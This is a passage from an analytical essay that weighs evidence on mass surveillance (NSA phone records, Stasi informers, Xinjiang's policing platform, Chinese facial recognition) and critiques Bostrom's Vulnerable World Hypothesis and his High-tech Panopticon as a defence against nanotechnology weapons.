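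The dispute became part of a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA in 2015. Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, presented his findings as evidence, and the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine them. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that views of the terrorism articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. He suggested that the Boston Marathon bombing in April might have caused the peak.

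Salzberg also plotted the 48 articles separately and found no common pattern of a rise followed by a drop in June. When he ran Penney's model on the separate articles, the average effects were the same, but the statistical support was weaker and some effects were no longer significant. Penney replied that separate charts add noise and that combining the articles was the right way to study an overall effect. Salzberg's data up to 2018 showed views at about the same level as in 2012 to 2014, even after he adjusted for phones.

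Each expert was giving evidence for one side, but the peak in April is a serious problem for Penney. The disclosures can't have caused a fall that began before them, although they may have made it steeper. His suggestion of a long-term and possibly permanent chill is the weakest part of the study. Salzberg's later figures don't support it, though they don't disprove it either, because views might have grown without the disclosures.

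Later writers have treated the finding differently. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) cites a 2019 study by Xie, Johnson and Gomez as suggesting no consistent chilling effect across languages, and adds that a longer period is needed to measure the effect. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, still presents the chilling effect as an established result.

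People have more reason to censor themselves when the authorities are arresting others for what they post. Turkish Twitter users had much more to fear after the attempted coup of 2016 than Americans reading about dirty bombs did in 2013, because the Turkish government arrested thousands of people, many of them following investigations into social media. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) describes a study by Tanash and colleagues that measured a change in what Turkish users tweeted after the coup attempt.

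### Informers and trust in East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, relied more on people than on machines. In the 1980s about 1% of East Germans were unofficial informers. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

Simply comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones could give the wrong answer, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. To avoid this problem, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. These counties could have the same laws and economic system but very different numbers of informers. The central government in Berlin made almost all policy and the districts merely carried it out, but the Stasi's district offices were fully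 responsible for securing their own territory, and some recruited many more informers than others.

The economists compared such counties after German reunification. A county might still have had more informers for some local reason, so they used only the part of the difference that they could predict from the average in the other counties of its district. The district borders were fairly arbitrary because the East German government had drawn them in a hurry in 1952. They disappeared after reunification. The estimated effects were larger where the counties on both sides had belonged to the same province before the Nazi period, and so probably had a similar culture.

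The economists measured spying by the density of informers in each county. An increase of one standard deviation, a little more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and worsened a measure of cooperative behaviour by 0.18. People in counties with that many more informers were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. They earned 84 euros less a month, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, and were less likely to be self-employed.

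The loss of trust came before the economic losses, which fits the economists' view that it led to them. Lower educational attainment seems to have been an important link. Lichter and colleagues reported the same persistent loss of trust in the study's 2021 journal version.

This is much better evidence of causation than Penney had. It still depends on neighbouring districts not differing in some other important way, such as the competence of local party officials. And because everyone in East Germany lived under the Stasi, comparing places with more and fewer informers can't measure the total harm surveillance did to the country. An effect of 0.1 of a standard deviation is small for any one person, but it is surprising that it outlasted both the Stasi and East Germany.

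Some of the damage may be specific to informers. East Germans who suspected a friend of informing had a reason to stop confiding in friends. Street cameras might do less harm to friendships, because they give people a reason to distrust the police instead. However, trust in institutions also suffered where there were more informers.

### Preventive policing in Xinjiang

The closest existing system to preventive policing is in Xinjiang, a region of western China with 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs. Police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the mobile app that connects officials to the database to see what the officials had to record and investigate.

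The platform combines information from sources such as checkpoints, cameras, phones and visits to people's homes. Officials enter personal details, including people's height, car colour and religious practice. The system then alerts officials to behaviour it classes as suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, often avoiding the front door, or using a phone registered to someone else. Officials investigate the people flagged, and Human Rights Watch found that some are detained and sent to political education camps.

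Taipei Times (2019) reported that some residents buried their phones in the desert because they thought the phones were monitoring them, but that this could count against them later if the surveillance system lost track of the device. Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, described the camps as one pen inside a series of bigger ones, which were "like virtual fences".

The Chinese government has said these measures are necessary to prevent terrorism and develop the region's economy. Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks before the campaign, so the threat was real, and mass detention may well have prevented some violence. The app shows what officials looked for, but nobody outside the government can check how many plots the platform uncovered or how many of the people it flagged had planned anything.

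Surveillance in Xinjiang shows how far a definition of terrorism can stretch. Freitas had worried that a monitoring system could not tell terrorists from freedom fighters, but most of the behaviour that officials look for in Xinjiang involves no violence. A person who uses the back door or borrows a phone might conceivably be hiding something, and once the authorities decide to act before any crime has happened, they have little else to go on.

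### Facial recognition and protest

Economists have also studied whether surveillance technology helps the Chinese government suppress unrest nationwide. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, they used 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

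They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also benefited. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and spending on it makes the country more innovative, which presumably improves the next generation of the technology.

The count of unrest comes from a database of news reports, so it may omit protests that censors kept out of the news. If towns that bought cameras also became better at censorship, the cameras would look more effective than they were. Even so, the result supports Freitas's suspicion that a system able to stop violent conspiracies would also stop legitimate opposition, since facial recognition works equally well on bombers and on people protesting about unpaid wages.

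The cycle also makes such a system harder to remove. The American phone programme had few supporters once the public knew about it, but a Chinese city that gave up facial recognition would face more protests, and local companies would lose a customer.

### Applying the evidence to nanoweapons

None of these governments watched everyone continuously. The NSA's phone records held no conversations, the Stasi had one informer for every hundred people, and the police in Xinjiang concentrated mainly on the region's Muslims. The failure of the phone programme shows that a huge collection of data may contain almost nothing useful about the people it is supposed to find, and that a government may claim otherwise until somebody with access to the secret files checks. It doesn't show that total surveillance would fail, because a system that recorded what people did with their hands at home would collect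 far more information than a list of phone calls.

Traditional policing may not work against nanotechnology weapons either. Informants and community tips work against people who belong to a movement, as most of the 225 people New America studied did in some sense. They could easily miss someone working alone with a nanofactory. If lone actors are the main threat, neither traditional policing nor the NSA's bulk records would offer much protection.

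The scale of the harm also matters. The Board judged the phone records by their value against attacks that might kill hundreds or thousands of people. If a nanoweapon could kill everyone, a programme that stopped one attack in a century could be very valuable, even if it was useless the rest of the time. But it would still have to stop that attack, and nothing in the American evidence suggests that bulk records would have done so.

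Evidence about the social harms seems to transfer better, because they depend on how people respond to being watched and what officials do with their power, rather than on the weapon. The size of the harms may differ, however. The evidence from East Germany and China comes from dictatorships, and the harm in Xinjiang came largely from the camps. A democracy with independent courts might run a similar database with much less cruelty, but the phone programme suggests that it might still let the system grow well beyond what its legislature intended.

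The electricity alerts in Xinjiang show how the problem might arise even under a careful government. Police looking for nanofactories could sensibly check households that used an unusual amount of electricity, but so many people have innocent reasons for high use that the police would make a great many visits for nothing. Later critics of preventive policing have tried to quantify this difficulty.

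Chilling effects could be more harmful in nanotechnology research than on Wikipedia. Drexler and Freitas both expected defences against replicators to come from open research by many people. The chemists best able to build a defence would read the same papers and run the same simulations as weapon designers, so a monitoring system would flag them first. If even a few per cent of them chose other subjects to avoid being flagged, the defences might arrive later.

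It would also be very hard to tell whether the surveillance was working. The Board and New America could examine what had led to each real terrorism case, but nobody has ever attempted an attack with a nanoweapon. If a government watched everyone for thirty years and no attack took place, officials could credit the system with deterring or catching every attacker, while critics could argue that there had never been any. Intercepted plots would help settle the question, but only if the government let outsiders examine the evidence.

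## 2019: Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, asked what governments would need if they faced an opponent who could destroy a civilisation alone, which the NSA and the Stasi never did. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

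### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
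- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve their worst coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15% of the population was nearly 1.2 billion people. That share of humanity is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

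Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumed that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis has no deadline, so a long run of harmless inventions could never refute it. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because the world might leave the default condition in time.

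### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. For his main illustration, Bostrom imagines a history in which a nuclear bomb needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of scarce plutonium or enriched uranium.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he and Albert Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason. Some would work it out, and some of those would talk. Scientists abroad would also make the discovery themselves.

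The government could then ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for years. After a few cities blew up, the authorities might pay informers, raid homes, monitor communications continuously and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, countries break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make another bomb. The danger returns whenever somebody relearns how to make glass and electricity.

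In *How civilization could destroy itself*, an interview at that year's TED conference, Bostrom (2019) changed the recipe for an easy nuclear bomb to baking sand in a microwave oven. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected that if nuclear explosions were so easy, they would have happened naturally and life would never have evolved. According to Amara's transcript, Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but don't happen by chance. A desktop nanofactory would be another example, so life's long survival gives little reassurance about what such a factory might make.

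The story shows what governments might do if a weapon of mass destruction needed no rare material. It gives no evidence about how likely such a weapon is.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of ordinary citizens is central to only one of them.

| Type | Cause of the devastation | Bostrom's example | Value of watching citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
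| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | May be necessary |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike" | Doubtful, and possibly harmful |
| Type-2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | "Worse global warming" | Usually unnecessary |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets" | Little, as there is no plot to find |

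Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Many attackers acting separately could destroy civilisation even if none of them could do so alone. If an average person could make a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Bostrom argues that in any large population some people would do this out of hatred or delusion, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

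A Type-2a vulnerability requires no unusual motives. During the Cold War, each superpower had missiles on submarines that would probably survive a surprise attack, so neither could strike first without expecting retaliation. If some technology had made the submarines easy to find, each side might have attacked for fear that the other would attack first.

In the Type-2b example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving and farming cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Governments would not have to catch polluters in advance, because dangerous emissions take years to build up and it would not matter if a few people escaped punishment.

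The Type-0 example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but they have made serious mistakes before. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

### Why Bostrom rules out the alternatives

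Bostrom arrives at surveillance by elimination. He considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He also considers narrower measures such as secrecy and control of materials. He concludes that only preventive policing and global governance could deal with black balls in general.

Like Drexler, Bostrom sees no prospect of halting technology altogether. A halt would have to stop nearly all invention everywhere, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particularly dangerous research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective work. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology posed a serious risk every month until defences were ready. But delay can't solve the problem if attack remains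 easier than defence once both technologies are fully developed.

Bostrom expects even less from changing motives as a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be or how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He suggests that a new technology might be about as likely to let an average person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

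His estimate is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that N people would attack and that devastation requires n of them to succeed. Halving N prevents the disaster only if n lies between N/2 and N. If the possible values of n extend over m factors of ten, up to N, and each factor is equally likely, then:

reduction in risk = log₁₀(2) / m ≈ 0.30 / m

With three factors of ten the reduction is 10%, and with six it is 5%.

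The same reasoning explains why Bostrom demands such reliable policing. If the police stopped a fraction c of the attackers, the risk would fall by a fraction log₁₀(1/(1 − c)) / m. With four factors of ten (m = 4), stopping 90% of attackers would reduce the risk by only a quarter, stopping 99% would halve it, and stopping 99.99% would remove it.

This calculation measures only whether the damage passes the threshold for devastation. If each attacker could destroy one city, halving the number of attackers might halve the number of cities destroyed. That would save an enormous number of lives even if civilisation still counted as devastated.

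Bostrom thinks screening people could help for the first few years, while a technology still needs special equipment and expertise. Molecular manufacturing is still at that stage.

Secrecy would fail because other scientists can rediscover a secret and because science rewards publishing first. Bostrom mentions attempts to restrict bird flu research, where the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. He adds that a completely successful cover-up would leave no public record, so secrecy may work more often than the known failures suggest.

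Controls on materials would fail for glass and batteries, and for the natural gas a nanofactory uses. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police are certain to catch every attacker. Bostrom also considers more caution and risk assessment, but one careful laboratory gives little protection if others are careless, and an assessment changes nothing unless somebody acts on it.

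He rejects each of these measures because it can't deal with every possible black ball, which is a very demanding test. A particular technology may have a weak point where it can be controlled, and several imperfect controls might together be enough. Bostrom accepts this for biology, suggesting that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. His argument therefore supports universal surveillance mainly as insurance against dangers that nobody has foreseen or found a less drastic way to control.

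Bostrom says little in the paper about physical defences, considering how much Drexler and Freitas relied on them. He notes that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection, and he would give priority to protective technologies. But he doesn't examine whether something like an active shield could make universal surveillance unnecessary.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate very intensive surveillance, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. His system would work as follows:

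1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions.
2. The tag encrypts its video and sound and uploads them continuously.
3. AI programs interpret the recording in real time, classifying the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings.
4. If they detect something suspicious, they send the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
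5. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
6. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People could take off the tag only in places covered by other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate parts of the body, and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Other programs and human supervisors would monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of all the ways a government could use such a system.

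In one variation he sketches, the AI could send an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alert the authorities only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. A more limited system might require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", though it would miss an attacker who had never attracted attention.

Sawyer's implants would also record everyone's life, but those recordings would normally stay private, whereas Bostrom's computers would constantly examine everyone's recordings. Encryption would not protect a conspirator, because the tag would record whatever the wearer typed or read on a screen.

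Such a system could watch someone using an unregistered nanofactory at home, which Freitas's satellites could not do. Whether it would stop them depends, as Bostrom notes, on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from permitted activities. Someone who downloaded a finished design and pressed a button might give the computers only a few seconds of evidence. Bostrom thinks existing technology, used to the fullest, could probably deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 problem, but he does not test this claim against any particular weapon.

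### What US$140 a person would cost

Bostrom calculates that, at around US$140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. This requires world GDP per person to be more than $14,000.

World GDP per person in 2019 was about $11,400 at market exchange rates, so the system would have taken about 1.2% of world GDP. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per person was roughly $17,500 and the share would have been about 0.8%. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers. By 2025, growth and inflation had raised GDP per person at market rates to roughly $14,000, so Bostrom's claim had become about right on either measure.

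The bigger uncertainty is the $140, which Bostrom offers as a condition, not an estimate. It comes to 38 cents a day for the tag, the network, the computing and the officers. If a tag sent one megabit per second, a modest rate for video, it would produce about 11 gigabytes a day. Keeping the last 30 days of recordings at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $78 a year, more than half the budget. A government could buy storage more cheaply or delete innocent recordings sooner, but several cameras on each tag would multiply the data.

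Bostrom adds that at $140 a person the system would plausibly save money even if no black ball ever appeared, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This assumes that the system works as intended. The saving would also vary greatly between countries, since $140 a person is a small sum in Switzerland but a large part of government spending in a very poor country.

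Bostrom imagines two ways people might come to accept such a system. They might drift into it as monitoring became cheaper and more convenient, or demand it after a disaster. If a few great cities had been destroyed, he expects there would be strong support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions another extreme measure, locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. The ratio would be similar, since at exactly 1% the police would imprison 99 harmless people for each attacker.

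### Where nanotechnology comes in

In the paper, Bostrom mentions molecular manufacturing by name only once, as "atomically precise manufacturing", when discussing global governance. He lists it with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and AI as something that might one day make a "safe first strike" possible between states. That is a Type-2a vulnerability, so the worry is closer to the unstable arms race Phoenix and Treder describe than to a terrorist with a nanofactory.

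He also cites Drexler's 1986 book in a passage about wars of conquest. He suggests that new technology might make land or physical resources more valuable and so give countries an economic reason to attack each other again.

Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much against such dangers, and thinks it might make them worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He allows that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that the overall effect would be harmful without a reliable way to settle international disputes.

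Bostrom's remedy is an authority strong enough to forbid every state to use the technology destructively, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version of the paper published in *Aeon* in 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that weapons that are easy to hide could make trustworthy verification unfeasible. Desktop factories would pose this problem because they too would be easy to hide.

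The older fear of small groups does appear in the TED interview. When Anderson asked about technologies that make mass destruction very easy, Bostrom named synthetic biology first and later added mosquito-sized killer robots, nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence. He did not explain how a small group would use nanotechnology.

A cheap nanofactory that could make weapons of mass destruction would clearly fit Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability. He explains what would follow if such a machine were possible, its locks failed and enough people misused it, but he gives no evidence for those claims. Anyone who cites the paper in support of surveillance against nanoweapons has to show separately that they are true.

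Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger everyone. Bostrom writes that a state that refused such surveillance on grounds of personal freedom or a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates. Hughes had similarly proposed sanctions and military force against countries that defied his regulator. Bostrom goes further in one respect, saying that as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency.

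### Why wait-and-see might fail

Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build anything like the Panopticon if it waited until it could see a specific danger. A laboratory might publish a harmless-looking result, and a blogger might explain the following week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Intense surveillance might then be necessary within days or even hours, but the system would take many years to build and make reliable, and winning political support would take even longer.

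Bostrom expects international agreement to be slower. The superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that their weapons could destroy them, and they still have not given the weapons up. Countries need time to understand a proposal, negotiate it and set up institutions, and one may withdraw just as another joins.

Bostrom therefore suggests that it may be feasible to build the capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance, but use only a small part of it at first. He acknowledges that this creates its own danger, and quotes a 2013 article about the NSA's phone records by Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Sanchez imagined a government that installs cameras in every home and for years activates them only with a warrant, until someone takes power who does not obey the law. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", and writes that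 building one means accepting a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned".

Bostrom gives three replies to the objection that such surveillance could increase the risk of totalitarianism. Designers could reduce the risk through structured transparency, by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system could operate. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. Even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise, the protection might be worth it.

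History gives the second reply some support, since the phone programme began in the months after September 2001, when few people wanted to argue about limits. But a careful project helps only if its safeguards remain in place through the next crisis. A frightened government that inherited a complete camera network could remove the restrictions much faster than it could build such a network.

The argument about timing is also much less persuasive for molecular manufacturing than for biology. A biologist might discover a dangerous technique using equipment that thousands of laboratories already own. A nanofactory builder would have to get from patterns of 18 carbon atoms to a working machine, and unless the work was entirely secret, others would probably see several stages of progress. Governments could use the intervening years to license equipment or prepare other defences. They would have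 less time if rapid advances in automated design sped up the work, or if a secret military programme got there first.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but can be outweighed. He calls this reason considerable, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge the overall balance, and says he discusses the downsides very little because they are already well known.

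Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It does not directly support using the same cameras against tax evasion, drugs or dissent, though they would record all of these. Bostrom suggests starting with modest measures in biology, such as background checks for some laboratory workers and better tracking of equipment, but he insists that these would protect against only some of the dangers.

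News reports often left out these qualifications. Before the journal published the article, one reader of the working paper had warned that journalists would treat the Panopticon as a real proposal. In April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that Bostrom had suggested "we implement" a system of freedom tags. The technology news site Futurism wrote about the surveillance he was "proposing". Both quoted his warning about "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

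The transcript does not support the stronger wording. Bostrom described what preventive policing would require, joked that people might accept a compulsory camera necklace more readily if it were called a freedom tag, and later interrupted Anderson's questions to stress the dangers. He told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* shows that the working paper's conclusion already used the term "pro tanto", so he did not invent this position to answer the press.

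The dispute resumed in late 2021, when Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that research on existential risk might increase harm and should account for the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe. They used Bostrom's paper as an example. In the online discussion that followed, several readers objected that Cremer and Kemp had turned a conditional argument into a recommendation for the present world. Another critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, drew a similar objection, and its author conceded having been "a little sloppy" in describing Bostrom's plan.

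Defenders of the criticism replied that readers' impressions matter as much as an author's intentions. Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of "policy implications" on the first page, and the *Aeon* article ends by urging people who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to protect civilisation. One commenter claimed that turnkey totalitarianism had been the centrepiece of the TED interview, but the phrase does not occur in the interview and surveillance takes up only a few minutes of it.

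The defenders are right about what Bostrom wrote, but the critics' complaint about presentation has some merit. A philosopher can reasonably examine only one side of a question. But officials who read only the policy box would learn that protection against such inventions requires worldwide real-time surveillance, but not that this surveillance might help a dictator stay in power. Bostrom discusses the main dangers of surveillance and world government in six sentences on the thirteenth page.

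## 2019 to 2026: Would preventive policing lower the total risk?

Bostrom did not try to judge whether preventive policing would do more good than harm. That depends on how many attackers it would stop, how much it would increase the chance of a lasting tyranny, and how bad an attack or such a tyranny would be. Nobody can measure these factors for a weapon that does not exist, but invented figures can show which of them matter most.

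### One plotter in a million

Suppose that one in every million people is planning an attack with a nanoweapon. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that makes 8,200 plotters. Suppose also that a monitoring system flags 99% of the plotters and, by mistake, 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, and a real system would probably be less accurate.

The system would flag 8,118 plotters and miss 82. It would also flag about 8.2 million innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person was a plotter would be only about 0.1%:

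8,118 / (8,118 + 8,199,992) ≈ 0.001

There would be about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, ten times as many as Bostrom thought the public might agree to imprison after losing a few great cities. If only one person in a billion were a plotter, the ratio would be a million to one, because there would be far fewer plotters but just as many false alarms.

Checking people again would help a great deal. The table assumes that all checks are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent.

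| The police act if | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single check raises an alarm | 82 | 8.2 million |
| Two checks both raise an alarm | 163 | 8,200 |
| Three checks all raise an alarm | 244 | 8 |
| Either of two checks raises an alarm | About 1 | 16.4 million |

If the police waited for two alarms, about half of their suspects would be plotters, but twice as many plotters would get through. If they acted on either alarm, they would catch almost every plotter and flag twice as many innocent people. In practice the mistakes would be correlated. A chemist with a home laboratory might look suspicious every time, and a plotter who knew how to fool one check might fool the next.

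Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would check people constantly. If the 0.1% rate of false alarms applied to each day, the average person would set one off about every three years, and there would be 8.2 million a day worldwide. If reviewing each recording took an officer five minutes, about 85,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all, which is a small police force for the whole world. Searching that many homes every day would not be feasible. Whether the system could work therefore depends largely on whether a quick look would be enough to clear someone. With a nanofactory it might not be, since the officer would have to recognise a weapon from a design on a screen.

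The missed plotters are a separate problem. If one successful attack would devastate civilisation, the chance of disaster is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of plotters the police fail to stop, and p is the chance that each of them succeeds.

| Chance that each unstopped plotter succeeds | Chance of disaster without policing | Chance of disaster with 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 56% |
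| 0.01% | 56% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.8% | 0.008% |

Policing makes the most difference in the middle row, where the weapon is so difficult to use that nearly all attackers fail without police intervention. Bringing the risk down to about 1% for the easier weapon in the top row would require police to miss no more than one plotter in 8,200. A detection rate of 99% would be far too low for the easy-to-use weapons that Bostrom's argument is mainly about.

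Nobody could confirm such a rate in advance either. Engineers usually train a program to recognise something by giving it many examples, and there are no recordings of anyone preparing a nanoweapon. Engineers could stage recordings, but the program would then learn to recognise only the attacks they had thought of.

### Could surveillance create attackers?

The illustration treats the number of plotters as fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom written for the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the number changes as people join and leave the apocalyptic residual. He thinks oppression drives many of its members into it.

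He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities later brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. While working at a secret army radio base, she receives a message from another planet warning humanity to stay silent. She answers it and invites an invasion. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian, radicalises more people and so creates a need for more surveillance. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising potential attackers.

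A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Ćirković gives no estimate of how many people oppression has radicalised in this way. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo also recruited its members in a democracy.

If the police stopped 99% of plotters, surveillance would have to increase the number of plotters a hundredfold before as many got through as without surveillance. If the police stopped only 30%, a 43% increase would be enough. Ćirković's warning therefore applies best to harsh and patchy surveillance, which is probably what governments would have for many years before they had anything better.

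The novel more convincingly illustrates another danger, attacks by trusted insiders. Ye sends her message from inside a military base, using equipment that the army has trusted her with. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A system that watched everyone would need a large staff with unusual access, and an attacker might join the staff to get that access.

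Ćirković also disputes Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. Technologies depend on earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, identify the dangerous ones and avoid them. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do but is routine for a mechanic. The approach suits molecular manufacturing fairly well, since Drexler and others have been designing and simulating its machines for decades without being able to build them.

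But attackers could use the map too. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told a journalist there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out a design. The bomb still needed plutonium, which is hard to get. A map showing that somebody could make an equally simple weapon in a nanofactory would be much more dangerous to publish.

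### Antidotes and untrustworthy governments

Some defenders of rapid technological progress think Bostrom underrates the chance that one invention will protect people from another. Cheap vaccines and better masks might stop an engineered germ without anyone watching the people who could make it. These critics want invention to speed up so that defences follow weapons sooner. If a weapon would arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, doubling the pace would bring them in 10 and 15 years, and the dangerous gap would shrink from ten years to five.

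The best reply is that a defence protects nobody until it is installed. If installation took eight years however quickly the defence was invented, the dangerous period would shrink only from 18 years to 13. A defence may also have to work everywhere to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Freitas's net against airborne replicators would have needed a million launch sites, whereas a single machine could start the attack. Still, the critics are right that Bostrom neglects such defences.

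The critics also attack the assumption that a powerful world government would use its power to keep people safe. Such a government would first have to stay in power. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away. The critics expect it to go further, seeking new weapons to stay ahead of its subjects and suppressing any invention that threatened its position, perhaps including defences. They point out that governments often fail to solve problems they could easily solve, and that many still pay farmers to pollute.

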